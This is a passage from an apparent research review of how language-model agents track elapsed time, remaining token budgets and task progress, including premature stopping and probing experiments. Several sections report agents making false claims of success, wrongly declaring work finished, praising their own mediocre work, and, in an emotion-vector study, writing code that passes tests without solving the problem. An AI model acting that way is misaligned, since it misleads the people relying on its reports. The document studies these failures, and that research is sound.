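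For 23 of the tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents how long a finished run had taken. When Sol could see the full session, its estimates were off by a factor of only 1.07. Such sessions contain many clues to the time, including file dates, log entries and lines such as "Finished in 2.34s". The agents evidently relied on these clues, because when the researchers removed them, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6.

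The comparison is imperfect because this condition also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, and with it any information about how much they had written. This matters most for the science questions in the sample, which agents answer almost entirely by reasoning. Excluding those questions, the errors after removal were factors of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

Even without explicit clues about the time, an agent can estimate how long it has been running from the length of the transcript. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events correlated with the true duration at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own estimates correlated slightly less, at 0.86 and 0.48. An agent could therefore appear to have a sense of time when it is only judging how much has happened, though these figures don't settle whether its estimates add any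 information beyond the event count.

### Working for a set time

An agent with access to a clock can check the elapsed time instead of estimating it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on each task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and every agent could check the time. Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of runs, Sol in 39 percent and Fable in 4 percent. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. On 34 of the tasks, the researchers also ran Astra in Fable's harness, Claude Code, and Fable in Astra's, Codex. Astra finished 27 percent of these runs on time in Claude Code, compared with 61 percent in Codex. But in either harness, Astra adjusted its working time to the request far more than Fable did, so the difference in how much they adjust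 comes mainly from the models.

According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable typically counts the requested time from its first clock reading, and either does not register or ignores the time it has already spent reasoning. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself against the 75 seconds, and answered after 15 minutes.

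Keeping time well also doesn't guarantee progress. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. Across tasks, the longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest, but the longer run scored higher on only about a quarter of them.

Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to manage its time with a timer tool. Late answers received no reward, and correct answers given on time received a higher reward if they used more of the time limit. During training, they multiplied the generation time reported to the model by a factor that imitated faster or slower hardware. The model therefore couldn't rely on a fixed conversion from tokens to seconds, which encouraged it to read the timer.

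The time limit was then set at three quarters of the model's normal reasoning time. On competition maths, the trained model finished 53 percent of problems on time and used the timer on all of them. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size, finished 30 percent on time and used the timer on 53 percent. The gain is consistent with better use of an external clock, and the experiment provides no evidence that the model has an internal one.

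### Time in the hidden states

None of these experiments examined hidden states, and the few studies that have examined them measured something other than elapsed time. In the closest study, *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) wrote prompts about scenarios with time horizons from one day to 500 years and trained linear probes to tell short horizons from long ones in seven open models. They then averaged the hidden states for each of ten horizons and measured how far each average lay along the probe's direction.

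The position rose with the logarithm of the horizon, so going from 1 day to 10 moved it about as far as going from 10 days to 100. This formula explained 91 to 95 percent of the variation on average across layers. However, the fit uses only ten averages, and many quantities that rise steadily would fit such a curve fairly well. More importantly, the prompts state or imply the horizon, so the probes detect how the models represent a duration they have read about, which doesn't require any time to pass.

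*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studies another kind of internal clock, found in diffusion language models. These models start from a sequence of masked tokens and fill it in over a series of steps. The paper trained small nonlinear probes to predict the current step from a single hidden state, and the probes explained more than half of the variation in step number at every layer. But the number of masked tokens normally falls from step to step, so the input also contains evidence of the current step. The probes also predict steps rather than elapsed seconds, and a step can take any length of time.

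Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, took the opposite approach and put the elapsed time into the hidden states themselves. Their prompts describe situations in which the right action depends on the time. For example, a stored result may be valid for one hour, so the model should reuse it after 5 minutes but refresh it after two hours. The prompt leaves out the elapsed time, τ. A separate module converts τ into 31 numbers (sines and cosines at 15 different speeds, and a logarithm) and uses them to change the hidden state h at each layer:

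h′ = h + α ⊙ (γ ⊙ h + β)

Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The module computes γ and β from τ, and α is a learned vector that controls how strong the change is. Siavoshian and colleagues froze the original weights of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and trained only this module and some small additions to the model, about 0.3 percent of all parameters. Each question had four possible answers.

| Condition | Correct answers |
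|---|---|
| True time in the hidden channel | 93% |
| Hidden channel set to zero | 55% |
| Time from another question in the hidden channel | 33% |
| Time in the prompt, model trained with timestamps | 99% |
| Time in the prompt, unmodified model | 37% |
| No time given, unmodified model | 37% |

The test that gave the model times from other questions provides the strongest evidence that it uses the signal. When the wrong time implied a different answer that was among the choices, the model chose that answer in 88 to 92 percent of cases. However, the signal comes from an outside clock, and Siavoshian and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the model tracks time itself. The ability is also fairly narrow. Accuracy was only 51 percent on questions about whether a usage quota had reset, a condition that had appeared in training only in combination with others.

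The last two rows of the table fit the TicToc results. Putting the time in the prompt did not help the unmodified model, while training it with timestamps brought it close to a perfect score.

Nobody appears to have published a probe for elapsed seconds in an agent's hidden states. Such a probe could find only the model's own estimate of the time, and it would have to do better than a count of tokens or events. Researchers could check this with the 15-minute test run from the invented example by having the tool print "finished in 900 s" in one copy of the transcript and "finished in 002 s" in another, which keeps the text almost the same length. At later steps, the probe's estimates for the two copies should differ by about 15 minutes if it reads elapsed time, and should be the same if it reads token position.

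A harder version would leave out the printed duration and compare the model's time estimates after a full test suite and after a file listing, with outputs of equal length. A higher estimate after the test suite would suggest that the model uses learned information about how long tools take. Researchers could then shift the estimate by steering and see whether the agent becomes more likely to look up an old share price again.

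## Remaining budget and premature stopping

An agent that knows how many tokens or minutes it has used still has to decide whether to go on. To decide well, it needs to know how much of its allowance is left and how much the rest of the task will take. If B is the allowance, C_k the amount used by step k, and C_T the amount used by the time the task is complete, then

left = B − C_k

needed = C_T − C_k

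At step 40 of the invented run, the agent has 40,000 tokens left. It should continue if the last two fixes would take another 25,000, but it cannot finish both if they would take 70,000. The agent can calculate how many tokens are left by subtraction, but it has to predict how many the fixes will take.

Remaining budget means how much of an agent's allowance is left, whether the allowance is counted in tokens, steps or money. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the term for the amount needed. Free space in the context window is a separate limit. An agent with 5,000 tokens of free space and 40,000 tokens of budget can use its full budget only if its harness compacts the context.

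### Four ways a run can end badly

Premature stopping means ending a run, or declaring it finished, when the agent could still do more of the required work. Suppose the invented run ends at step 40 with three of the five fixes working.

| What happens | Name |
|---|---|
| The agent stops, although 40,000 tokens are enough for the last two fixes | Premature stop |
| The agent stops because the last two fixes need a password that only the user has | Justified stop |
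| The harness ends the run at a limit | Forced cut-off |
| The agent reports that all five fixes work | False claim of success |

A false claim can accompany any of the other three, because it concerns what the agent reports and not when it stops. Researchers often can't tell from a transcript whether a stop was premature, since that depends on what would have happened if the agent had continued. They can find out by resuming the run from the same point several times and counting how often the agent completes the task.

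### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its context window

*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) describes the best-documented case of premature stopping. Cognition had to redesign its coding agent, Devin, for Anthropic's new model. As the model neared what it estimated was the end of its context window, it began summarising its progress and rushed to finish the task. It took shortcuts or left work incomplete even when it had plenty of context left. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

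The model also wrote more notes near the end of its context window, sometimes using more tokens on summaries than on the problem. It ran many tools in parallel early on and became more cautious near the limit. Running tools in parallel filled the window faster, so the model started rushing sooner.

An instruction at the start of the prompt was not enough to stop the model from wrapping up early, so Cognition repeated it at the end. Cognition also got the model to behave normally by switching on a test version with a one-million-token window and capping its use at 200,000 tokens.

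This result suggests that token position alone does not cause the rushing. After 180,000 tokens, a model with a 200,000-token window has 20,000 left, while one with a million-token window has 820,000 left. The behaviour differed even though the position was the same. However, Cognition does not say how many runs it compared, and the test version may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced that Sonnet 4.5 tracks its available tokens. The model did not have to estimate this number from the text, because Anthropic's servers supplied it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the servers put the size of the context window at the start of the prompt and add a notice after every tool call, for example that the model has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 remaining. Yet Cognition found that the model consistently underestimated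 how much space it had left, while giving very precise figures. Cognition does not explain how these errors arose if the notices were correct.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in a harness for building complete applications. Compaction did not solve the problem, so its engineers used context resets, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a structured handoff from the previous one. Compaction and resets both lower the token position, so position alone cannot explain why only the resets worked. The difference may be that a compacted history still reads like the history of a long run. But the handoff also includes the next steps, which could be what keeps the new agent working.

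### Later models

Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped rushing, and Anthropic removed the resets from its harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes them as "dead weight" on that model. Better training may explain the change. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the automatic notices, so Opus 4.5 may have improved partly because it did not receive a countdown.

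Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, is consistent with this. It warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or cuts back its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the count or reassure the model that plenty of context remains.

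Newer models can still stop early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lists ending a turn before the work is done as a problem developers may see. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's timed experiments, Fable 5.1 extended its work far less than requested, though this may have had little effect on its results, since longer runs usually did not score higher.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) gives a more favourable account. Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, says that agents based on earlier models stayed on task for a few minutes, or perhaps an hour, whereas Fable 5 has worked for eight hours overnight and made real progress. This is a customer story on Anthropic's own website, so it is evidence that such runs happen, but it does not show how often the model stops early.

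The countdown in Anthropic's task budgets is meant to influence when the model stops, so that it can prioritize and finish with a summary instead of hitting a limit partway through an action. The budget is advisory and the model may exceed it, but it still marks where the work should end. By contrast, work can continue after the context window fills if the harness compacts the context.

Even this countdown can be misleading, so a model that reads it correctly could still have the wrong figure for its remaining budget. If a developer's software compacts the history without passing on the number of tokens already used, the countdown restarts from the full budget. When the user sends a new message, the model gets a fresh budget, but the countdown currently still subtracts any earlier conversation that remains in the context.

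### Giving up on long puzzles

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reasoning models give up because a task seems too long. The study gave six models 270 problems based on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 12 disks take 4,095. All the problems were well within the models' token limits.

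A panel of language models then searched the reasoning traces for statements that the task exceeded the tested model's capacity. The researchers counted a failure as anxiety-driven if the model abandoned the problem with such a statement, and as a capability failure if it attempted the problem and got it wrong.

| Model | Share of failures that were anxiety-driven |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
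| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model whose behaviour Cognition described, has the second-lowest share. Sonnet 3.7 has the highest, although Anthropic's documentation indicates that it receives no countdown. Giving up on a long puzzle may therefore be a different problem from rushing at the end of a long coding session. The method detects only explicit statements, so it would miss a model that cuts corners without saying so.

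When Igbinedion and colleagues controlled for the model and the number of disks, attempts with signs of anxiety were correct 15 percentage points less often. Correct answers with such signs were about 2,300 tokens longer than those without. But an attempt that is going badly could produce both the anxiety and the wrong answer. Part of the accuracy gap also follows from the measure itself, because a model that abandons a problem cannot get it right.

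Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behaviour to overestimates of the tokens a task requires. After each attempt, they asked the model how many tokens the solution had required, then divided its answer by the actual number. The models overestimated by about 24 percent when they had shown anxiety and underestimated by 19 percent when they had not.

This ratio is hard to interpret for unfinished solutions. For example, a model might give up after 8,000 tokens on a problem that takes 20,000. If it then correctly estimates 20,000, the ratio is 2.5, which counts as a large overestimate. The model was also asked after the attempt, so we can't conclude from its answer that an overestimate made it stop.

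Training can reduce the behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no signs of anxiety. They trained it only on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers.

| Disks | Anxiety rate, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% → 2% | 96.7% → 96.7% |
| 5 | 28% → 12% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| 7 | 63% → 34% | 3.3% → 6.7% |

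With seven disks, the anxiety rate fell by almost half, but accuracy barely rose. Most of the problems the model had previously abandoned were evidently too hard for it, so many of those stops were not premature. With five disks, training on all correct solutions, including those with signs of anxiety, lowered accuracy to 46.7 percent, so the choice of examples mattered, not just the extra practice.

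### Forecasting what a task still needs

In tasks that involve repeated actions, models tend to make the opposite error and underestimate what they still need. Lin and colleagues tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse with limits on cost, time and storage. They recorded each run without a budget limit, then replayed it up to each step, told the model how much it had used, and asked for either a range for the amount still needed or a judgment that the task had become impossible.

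In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges that missed the true value were more often too low than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. An agent with this bias would tend to work too long, so forecasts that are too high are an unlikely cause of premature stopping in tasks like these.

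Lin and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts contained more than an extrapolation from past spending. The warehouse task always has T = 12 turns, so a simple rule can assume that the average cost per turn so far will continue:

needed = (C_k / k) × T − C_k

If an agent has spent $30,000 in three turns, the rule predicts 10,000 × 12 − 30,000 = $90,000 more. The models usually forecast storage use more accurately than this rule, particularly early in a run, but the rule was often just as good at forecasting cost. A reasonable cost forecast therefore does not show that a model is tracking its progress, because the model could get the same result from its past spending and the number of turns.

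The researchers then calculated what would happen if a harness ended each run as soon as the model called the task impossible.

| Model | Steps of successful runs wrongly called impossible | Tokens saved on failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 6.6% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.2% | 28.2% |

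This policy would lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Each lost success is a run that the harness would stop prematurely after prompting the model for a verdict. The figures therefore do not measure how often agents stop early on their own.

### Changing the stated budget

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested how a stated budget affects agents that look up answers in a source that may keep failing. Agents typically answered on their last allowed action, regardless of what they had learned. With a budget of 16 actions instead of eight, they made about twice as many calls to the failing source but succeeded no more often.

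Other instructions can make agents stop too soon. Some questions relied on a source that would fail three times and then recover. When the prompt told agents that they could answer without evidence, one model answered 55 percent of these questions before getting any real result.

A small informal test, *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a false notice that about 500 tokens remained, when it had many more. On a task that asked for a plan followed by code, the plan became 35 percent shorter relative to the code. Still, all 50 answers across five kinds of task passed the author's automatic checks.

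The author also set a real limit of 250 tokens without telling the model, and 82 percent of the answers under that limit broke off before the end. The limit forced these cut-offs, so they are not evidence about premature stopping. The test used only single replies, and a false notice might have a larger effect late in a long run, when an agent can choose to leave whole parts of a task undone.

### Four possible causes

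Premature stopping could come from a wrong estimate of the budget, a wrong judgement that the work is done, a habit learned from short training episodes, or a reaction to signs of difficulty. These causes are hard to tell apart from an ordinary transcript, because finished work and errors both accumulate as the budget shrinks.

Researchers could separate the causes by copying a run shortly before the agent stops, changing one thing in each copy and letting the copies continue.

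| Possible cause | Change that should keep the agent working |
|---|---|
| Wrong estimate of the budget | Show a larger figure for the tokens left |
| Wrong judgement that the work is done | Show a test result that reveals the missing work |
| Habit from short training episodes | Remove earlier steps that are irrelevant to the task |
| Reaction to difficulty | Replace error messages with neutral text of the same length |

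If the larger budget figure is the only change that keeps the agent working, a wrong estimate is the likely cause. If several changes work, there may be more than one cause.

Cognition's use of a million-token window is close to the first of these tests, and the result supports the explanation that models stop early because they misjudge their remaining budget. Anthropic's observation that Fable 5 tries to wrap up mostly when it sees a countdown also supports this. However, Fable 5 may read the countdown correctly but wrongly expect the run to end at zero. If the harness compacts the context, the run can continue after the space runs out.

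Misjudging the remaining budget cannot explain every premature stop. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's work on harnesses, describes agents that start a new session, see the progress already made and wrongly declare the whole project finished, when almost the entire context window is free. In Anthropic's customer story, Alberti describes a similar mistake by earlier models, which would settle on the first plausible explanation for a software incident and stop investigating.

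There is less evidence that models stop early out of a habit learned in training. If a model never worked for more than 100 steps during training, it might learn to wrap up by then. Cognition's result does not fit the simplest version of this idea, in which the model stops after a certain amount of text, because a larger window changed the behaviour at the same lengths. But the model could have learned to wrap up whenever the figure for remaining tokens gets low. Cognition suspects that training explains why Sonnet 4.5 becomes more cautious with parallel tools near the limit. A direct test would compare models trained on episodes of different lengths, and no developer appears to have published one.

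Models in the Tower of Hanoi study gave up more often as the number of disks rose. Each extra disk makes the puzzle harder, but it also doubles the length of the solution. To separate the effects of difficulty and length, researchers would need to test models on short, hard problems and long, easy ones.

### What is active as the budget runs low

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) provides some evidence from the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, ran the stories back through it, and found a characteristic vector for each emotion. Deep into a coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model detected how quickly it was using its token budget.

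This single example does not show whether the vector keeps rising as the budget shrinks or whether it leads to early stopping. The researchers also found that emotion vectors mostly reflect what is relevant to the current passage rather than a lasting emotional state. The vector may therefore have responded to a sentence about running out of tokens rather than to an internal count of remaining tokens.

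The evidence on difficulty is stronger. In coding tasks with no legitimate solution, the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt and spiked when the model considered cheating. Steering with it made the model more likely to write code that passed the tests without solving the problem, while steering with the "calm" vector made this less likely. Cheating sometimes increased without any visible sign of emotion in the text. A reaction to difficulty can thus change how a model ends a task, though the outcome here is closer to a false claim of success than to a premature stop.

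No published experiment appears to test whether any such vector makes agents stop early, or to probe an agent's hidden states for its remaining budget. A false budget notice would be a good way to test whether the model copies the stated budget or keeps its own count. A probe's estimate should match the notice in the first case and the true amount in the second.

### Fixes

Developers can try to correct the model's assumptions about its budget. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests telling the model that the harness will compact its context automatically, so it should save its progress and keep working. This only helps if the harness does compact the context. Otherwise, an agent that follows the advice will eventually reach the context limit, and the server will cut it off in the middle of a response.

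An outside check is more useful when an agent wrongly judges that its work is done. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre. Its harness therefore uses a separate evaluator, which operates the finished application like a user and sends the work back if it falls below set standards.

In one comparison, a single agent built a game maker whose games did not respond to the controls, while the full harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. The two setups differed in more than the evaluator, because the harness also included a planner that expanded the original request. The evaluator itself needed several rounds of adjustment because at first it found real problems but approved the work anyway.

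Developers can also prompt the agent to check for unfinished work before it stops. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 recommends telling the agent to reread its last paragraph before ending a turn. If the paragraph contains a plan or a promise of work not yet done, the agent should do that work immediately.

All these fixes keep the agent working, which wastes tokens if the task is hopeless. The models that Lin and colleagues tested already recognised failure late, and telling them never to stop could make this worse. The Fable 5 prompt still lets the agent end its turn when it needs something that only the user can provide.

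## What has been done and what is left

Whether a stop is premature depends on what the agent has achieved and what the task still requires. If a task has n requirements, with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, task progress after step k is

P_k = w₁s₁(k) + w₂s₂(k) + … + wₙsₙ(k)

where sᵢ(k) is 1 if requirement i holds after step k and 0 otherwise. Unlike the step count k, P_k can stay flat or fall.

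From the tests they run after every edit, Silva and colleagues record something coarser, four yes-or-no properties of the program:

- It parses or compiles.
- It passes the benchmark's test suite.
- Fewer tests fail than at the start of the run.
- At least one test that passed at the start now fails.

The table continues the invented run, with one test for each fix. The program parses in every row but passes all its tests only in the last.

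| Step | What has happened | Fixes working | Fewer failures than at the start | Old test broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0 of 5 | no | no |
| 40 | Three fixes work | 3 of 5 | yes | no |
| 41 | An edit breaks the second fix | 2 of 5 | yes | no |
| 42 | An edit breaks an old feature | 2 of 5 | yes | yes |
| 60 | The agent has repaired both and made the last two fixes | 5 of 5 | yes | no |

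At step 41, progress falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but none of the four properties changes, so even perfect probes for them would miss this setback. The test for the second fix doesn't count as an old test that the agent has broken, because it was already failing at the start.

### Reading the state of a program

The 22,714 runs come from two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, working in a simple harness called mini-swe-agent. The models attempted 500 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Verified and 731 tasks in several programming languages from SWE-Bench Pro, all of them real software issues.

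Silva and colleagues recorded hidden states at every fifth token the models wrote, 22.4 million in total. Each hidden state has the label of the most recent edit, or of the original program if the agent has not made an edit. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes at the best of the five layers tested.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
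| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Passes its tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fewer failures than at the start | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Old test broken | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50 to 0.51. Most of the real probes did best in the middle layers. Probes of Qwen for whether the program passes its tests scored 0.65 on Verified after layer 1, 0.83 after layer 31 and 0.75 after layer 40, the last.

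Parsing is an exception. On Verified, more than 92 percent of the labels are positive, which leaves few failures to learn from. On Pro, the layer-1 probes come within 0.02 of the best score, so they may rely on something simple, such as the programming language. Consistent with this, parsing probes trained on one benchmark and tested on the other scored at most 0.56.

The probes for passing tests transferred much better. Qwen's probes scored 0.77 and 0.78 on the benchmark they had not been trained on, and Laguna's scored 0.65 and 0.67. The probes therefore probably do not just recognise particular tasks or code repositories.

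However, a much simpler signal could also transfer, which is whether the agent has edited anything yet. Before its first edit, the agent cannot have reduced the number of failing tests or broken one that used to pass. The program should not pass all its tests either, since the benchmarks consist of unsolved issues. Three of the four labels are therefore negative at this stage, so a probe can get many of them right from this signal alone.

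Suppose that 50 of 100 hidden states come before the first edit. Of the other 50, 25 belong to programs that pass their tests and 25 to programs that fail. A probe that detects only whether an edit has happened ranks the 25 passing states above the 50 pre-edit states and ties them with the 25 failing states. Its AUROC is (50 + 12.5)/75 = 0.83, the same as the best real score for passing tests.

These proportions are invented, so the example does not show that the real probes work this way. But neither shuffling the labels nor testing on new tasks would detect such a probe, and Silva and colleagues do not report a baseline for one. Scoring the probes only on hidden states after the first edit would remove the problem.

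### Predicting later edits

Silva and colleagues also trained separate probes to predict each property k steps later, for k up to 50. They call the distance at which this works the latent programming horizon. For Laguna, the approximate AUROC for passing tests was as follows:

| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The researchers conclude that agents anticipate the results of edits up to about 25 steps before making them. But a probe could score this well without any information about future edits, because the label often stays the same. The median run has only two edits in 52 steps, and an edit to a failing program often leaves it failing.

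The effect of such persistence is easy to calculate. Suppose a probe reads the current label with an AUROC of A, and a fraction f of the labels has changed k steps later. If both labels are equally common and equally likely to change, and the changes are unrelated to the probe's errors, its AUROC for the later label is

0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − 2f)

On Verified, A is 0.77, and the formula gives the observed 0.55 at 25 steps if 41 percent of the labels have changed. On Pro, A is 0.82, and the formula gives the observed 0.65 if 27 percent have changed. If fewer labels changed, a probe with no foresight would score higher than observed. Silva and colleagues do not report how many labels changed.

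Task difficulty could also help a probe, which can predict a working program from the first step if it recognises that the task is easy. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, who reused some of these runs to predict failure, cite an earlier model that predicted success on new Verified tasks from properties of the task alone, with an AUROC of 0.84. Because persistence weakens as more edits intervene while difficulty stays the same, the two together would produce the observed curve, which falls steeply for about 25 steps and then levels off above chance.

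| Control | What it checks | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Whether the probe is fitting noise | yes |
| Separate tasks for training and testing | Whether it memorises tasks | yes |
| Same hidden states for every k | Whether the sample changes with the horizon | yes |
| Repeat with k up to 15 | Whether leaving out short runs matters | yes |
| Prediction from the current label | Persistence | no |
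| Prediction from the task's usual outcome | Difficulty | no |
| Prediction from the step number | Position in the run | no |

The main analysis leaves out the last 50 steps of every run. Because runs were limited to 100 steps, its hidden states come only from the first 50 steps of runs longer than 50 steps. The fourth control addresses this by limiting k to 15, which let the researchers keep 90 to 99 percent of the runs. The scores again rose as the edit got closer.

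The probe may still be able to predict later success to some extent, since an agent that has just found the faulty line is more likely to have a working program ten steps later than one that is still searching. The repeated attempts allow a stricter test. Researchers could take attempts at the same task whose programs all fail at the same step, and have the probe predict which programs will pass 25 steps later. The probe could not then rely on the current label, the task or the step number, because these would be the same for every attempt.

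### Planning horizons in small models

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied how many tokens ahead small models plan. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-3 on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs. They compressed the hidden states for the whole prompt into one code and the last-layer hidden state at each later token into another. They compared the codes using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other.

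On the grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the shorter path-finding task, where the model had to name two nodes between a fixed start and goal, the prompt's code contained more information about the second node than the first. The researchers suggest the model may work backwards from the goal.

The horizon seems to depend on the task. But the prompt also determines which paths are correct, so a summary of the prompt would share information with later tokens even if the model had not planned them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning.

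The probing results were inconclusive. Small networks given all the prompt's hidden states predicted the next token of a grammar sequence clearly better than chance, but not the tokens after it. Networks trained to predict later hidden states had similar errors no matter how far ahead they predicted.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that comparing such errors can mislead, because some targets are easier to predict than others. Suppose X is a random number from 0 to 10, Y₁ is always 0, and Y₂ equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe predicts Y₁ from X without error, though X contains no information about Y₁. It does worse on Y₂, even though Y₂ depends on X.

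AUROC avoids the extreme case because it requires both positive and negative labels. But the coding labels can still differ between runs while hardly changing within a run, which is enough to make a distant outcome predictable.

### Distance to a goal on a grid

When an agent has to reach a goal on a grid, researchers can measure the remaining work exactly, because a standard algorithm can find the shortest path. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares with varying numbers of walls. At each step, the model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned, and chose one move.

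The prompt showed only the current grid, so the model could not count its earlier moves. This setup separates the remaining distance from the steps spent. If the goal is ten moves away and the agent makes five moves towards it and one away, it has spent six steps but is only four moves closer, with 10 − 5 + 1 = 6 still to go.

The researchers trained probes on hidden states from just before and just after the model's reasoning.

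| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square, accuracy | 75% | 60% |
| Next move, accuracy | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Distance to the goal, average error (nonlinear probe) | 3.2 moves | 2.7 moves |
| Distance to the goal, R² (linear probe) | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Number of moves in the plan, exact matches | 16% | 19% |

The first row comes from a small nonlinear network that takes a hidden state and the coordinates of a square and predicts whether the square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11 × 11 grids, the network was 76 percent accurate, compared with 39 percent for linear probes. The decoded maps are blurry, but even on the largest grids the estimated positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average.

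On average, 58 percent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Some of this agreement could be coincidence, since one or two of the four possible moves are usually right on any map.

Arghal and colleagues trained a small decoder to predict up to ten planned moves at once from the model's hidden states. The next move was easier to decode after the model had reasoned, which is unsurprising because it has usually settled on a move by then. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode from the hidden states before the reasoning. The decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

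Random moves are a weak baseline, however, because paths often continue in a straight line. If each move repeats the previous one 60 percent of the time, guessing the same direction for all five moves is right in 0.25 × 0.6⁴ = 3.2 percent of cases. The decoded plan is less impressive than the comparison with 0.1 percent makes it seem.

Grid size could explain part of the distance result. Larger grids allow longer paths, and they also make the prompt longer. Each square is one token, so a 15 × 15 grid takes up 225 tokens and a 7 × 7 grid only 49. A probe could therefore estimate the distance partly from prompt length. Arghal and colleagues do not report the distance probe's score with grid size held constant.

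The decoder's estimates of plan length were typically off by one move. They averaged 4.8 moves before reasoning and 5.1 after, compared with 4.9 for the real plans. But always guessing five would match that average about as well, and the paper doesn't report that baseline. The decoder also predicts the whole path from the start, so it estimates the size of the task rather than the agent's progress through it.

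The researchers then checked whether changing the hidden states would change the agent's move. They replaced hidden states with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere and a different move was right. None of the 456 single-layer replacements changed the move. Replacing the states in all layers at once did change it, but at the grid's own tokens this is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. The model may spread the information over many layers, but these results don't show that it uses the information the probes decoded.

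### The search for a general signal

None of these experiments finds a single "percentage complete" signal that works across tasks. The coding probes read properties of programs, and the grid probes read positions and distances. A general signal would have to work on a kind of task absent from the probe's training data and fall after a setback.

In the closest attempt, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They trained linear probes to predict the fraction of time remaining in ten simulated tasks, such as putting a fruit on a plate. This fraction is 1 − t/T, where t is the current time step and T is the length of a successful demonstration.

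The best-known confound is weaker here because the model gets only the current images, the arm's position and the instruction, so it cannot count earlier steps. A probe on the first language layer still predicted the label with an R² of 0.95.

But the probe's estimates hardly depended on the task. When the researchers changed "pear" to "apple" in the instruction and left the images unchanged, the estimates stayed nearly the same. The probe had probably learned what scenes look like late in a demonstration.

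Another probe, in layer 10, was trained on examples with swapped instructions, all labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but it learned to do so directly from those labels, which only approximate true progress on the new task. Its R² on normal examples was only 0.33. In all ten trials where the instruction named a different fruit, the robot still reached for the original one.

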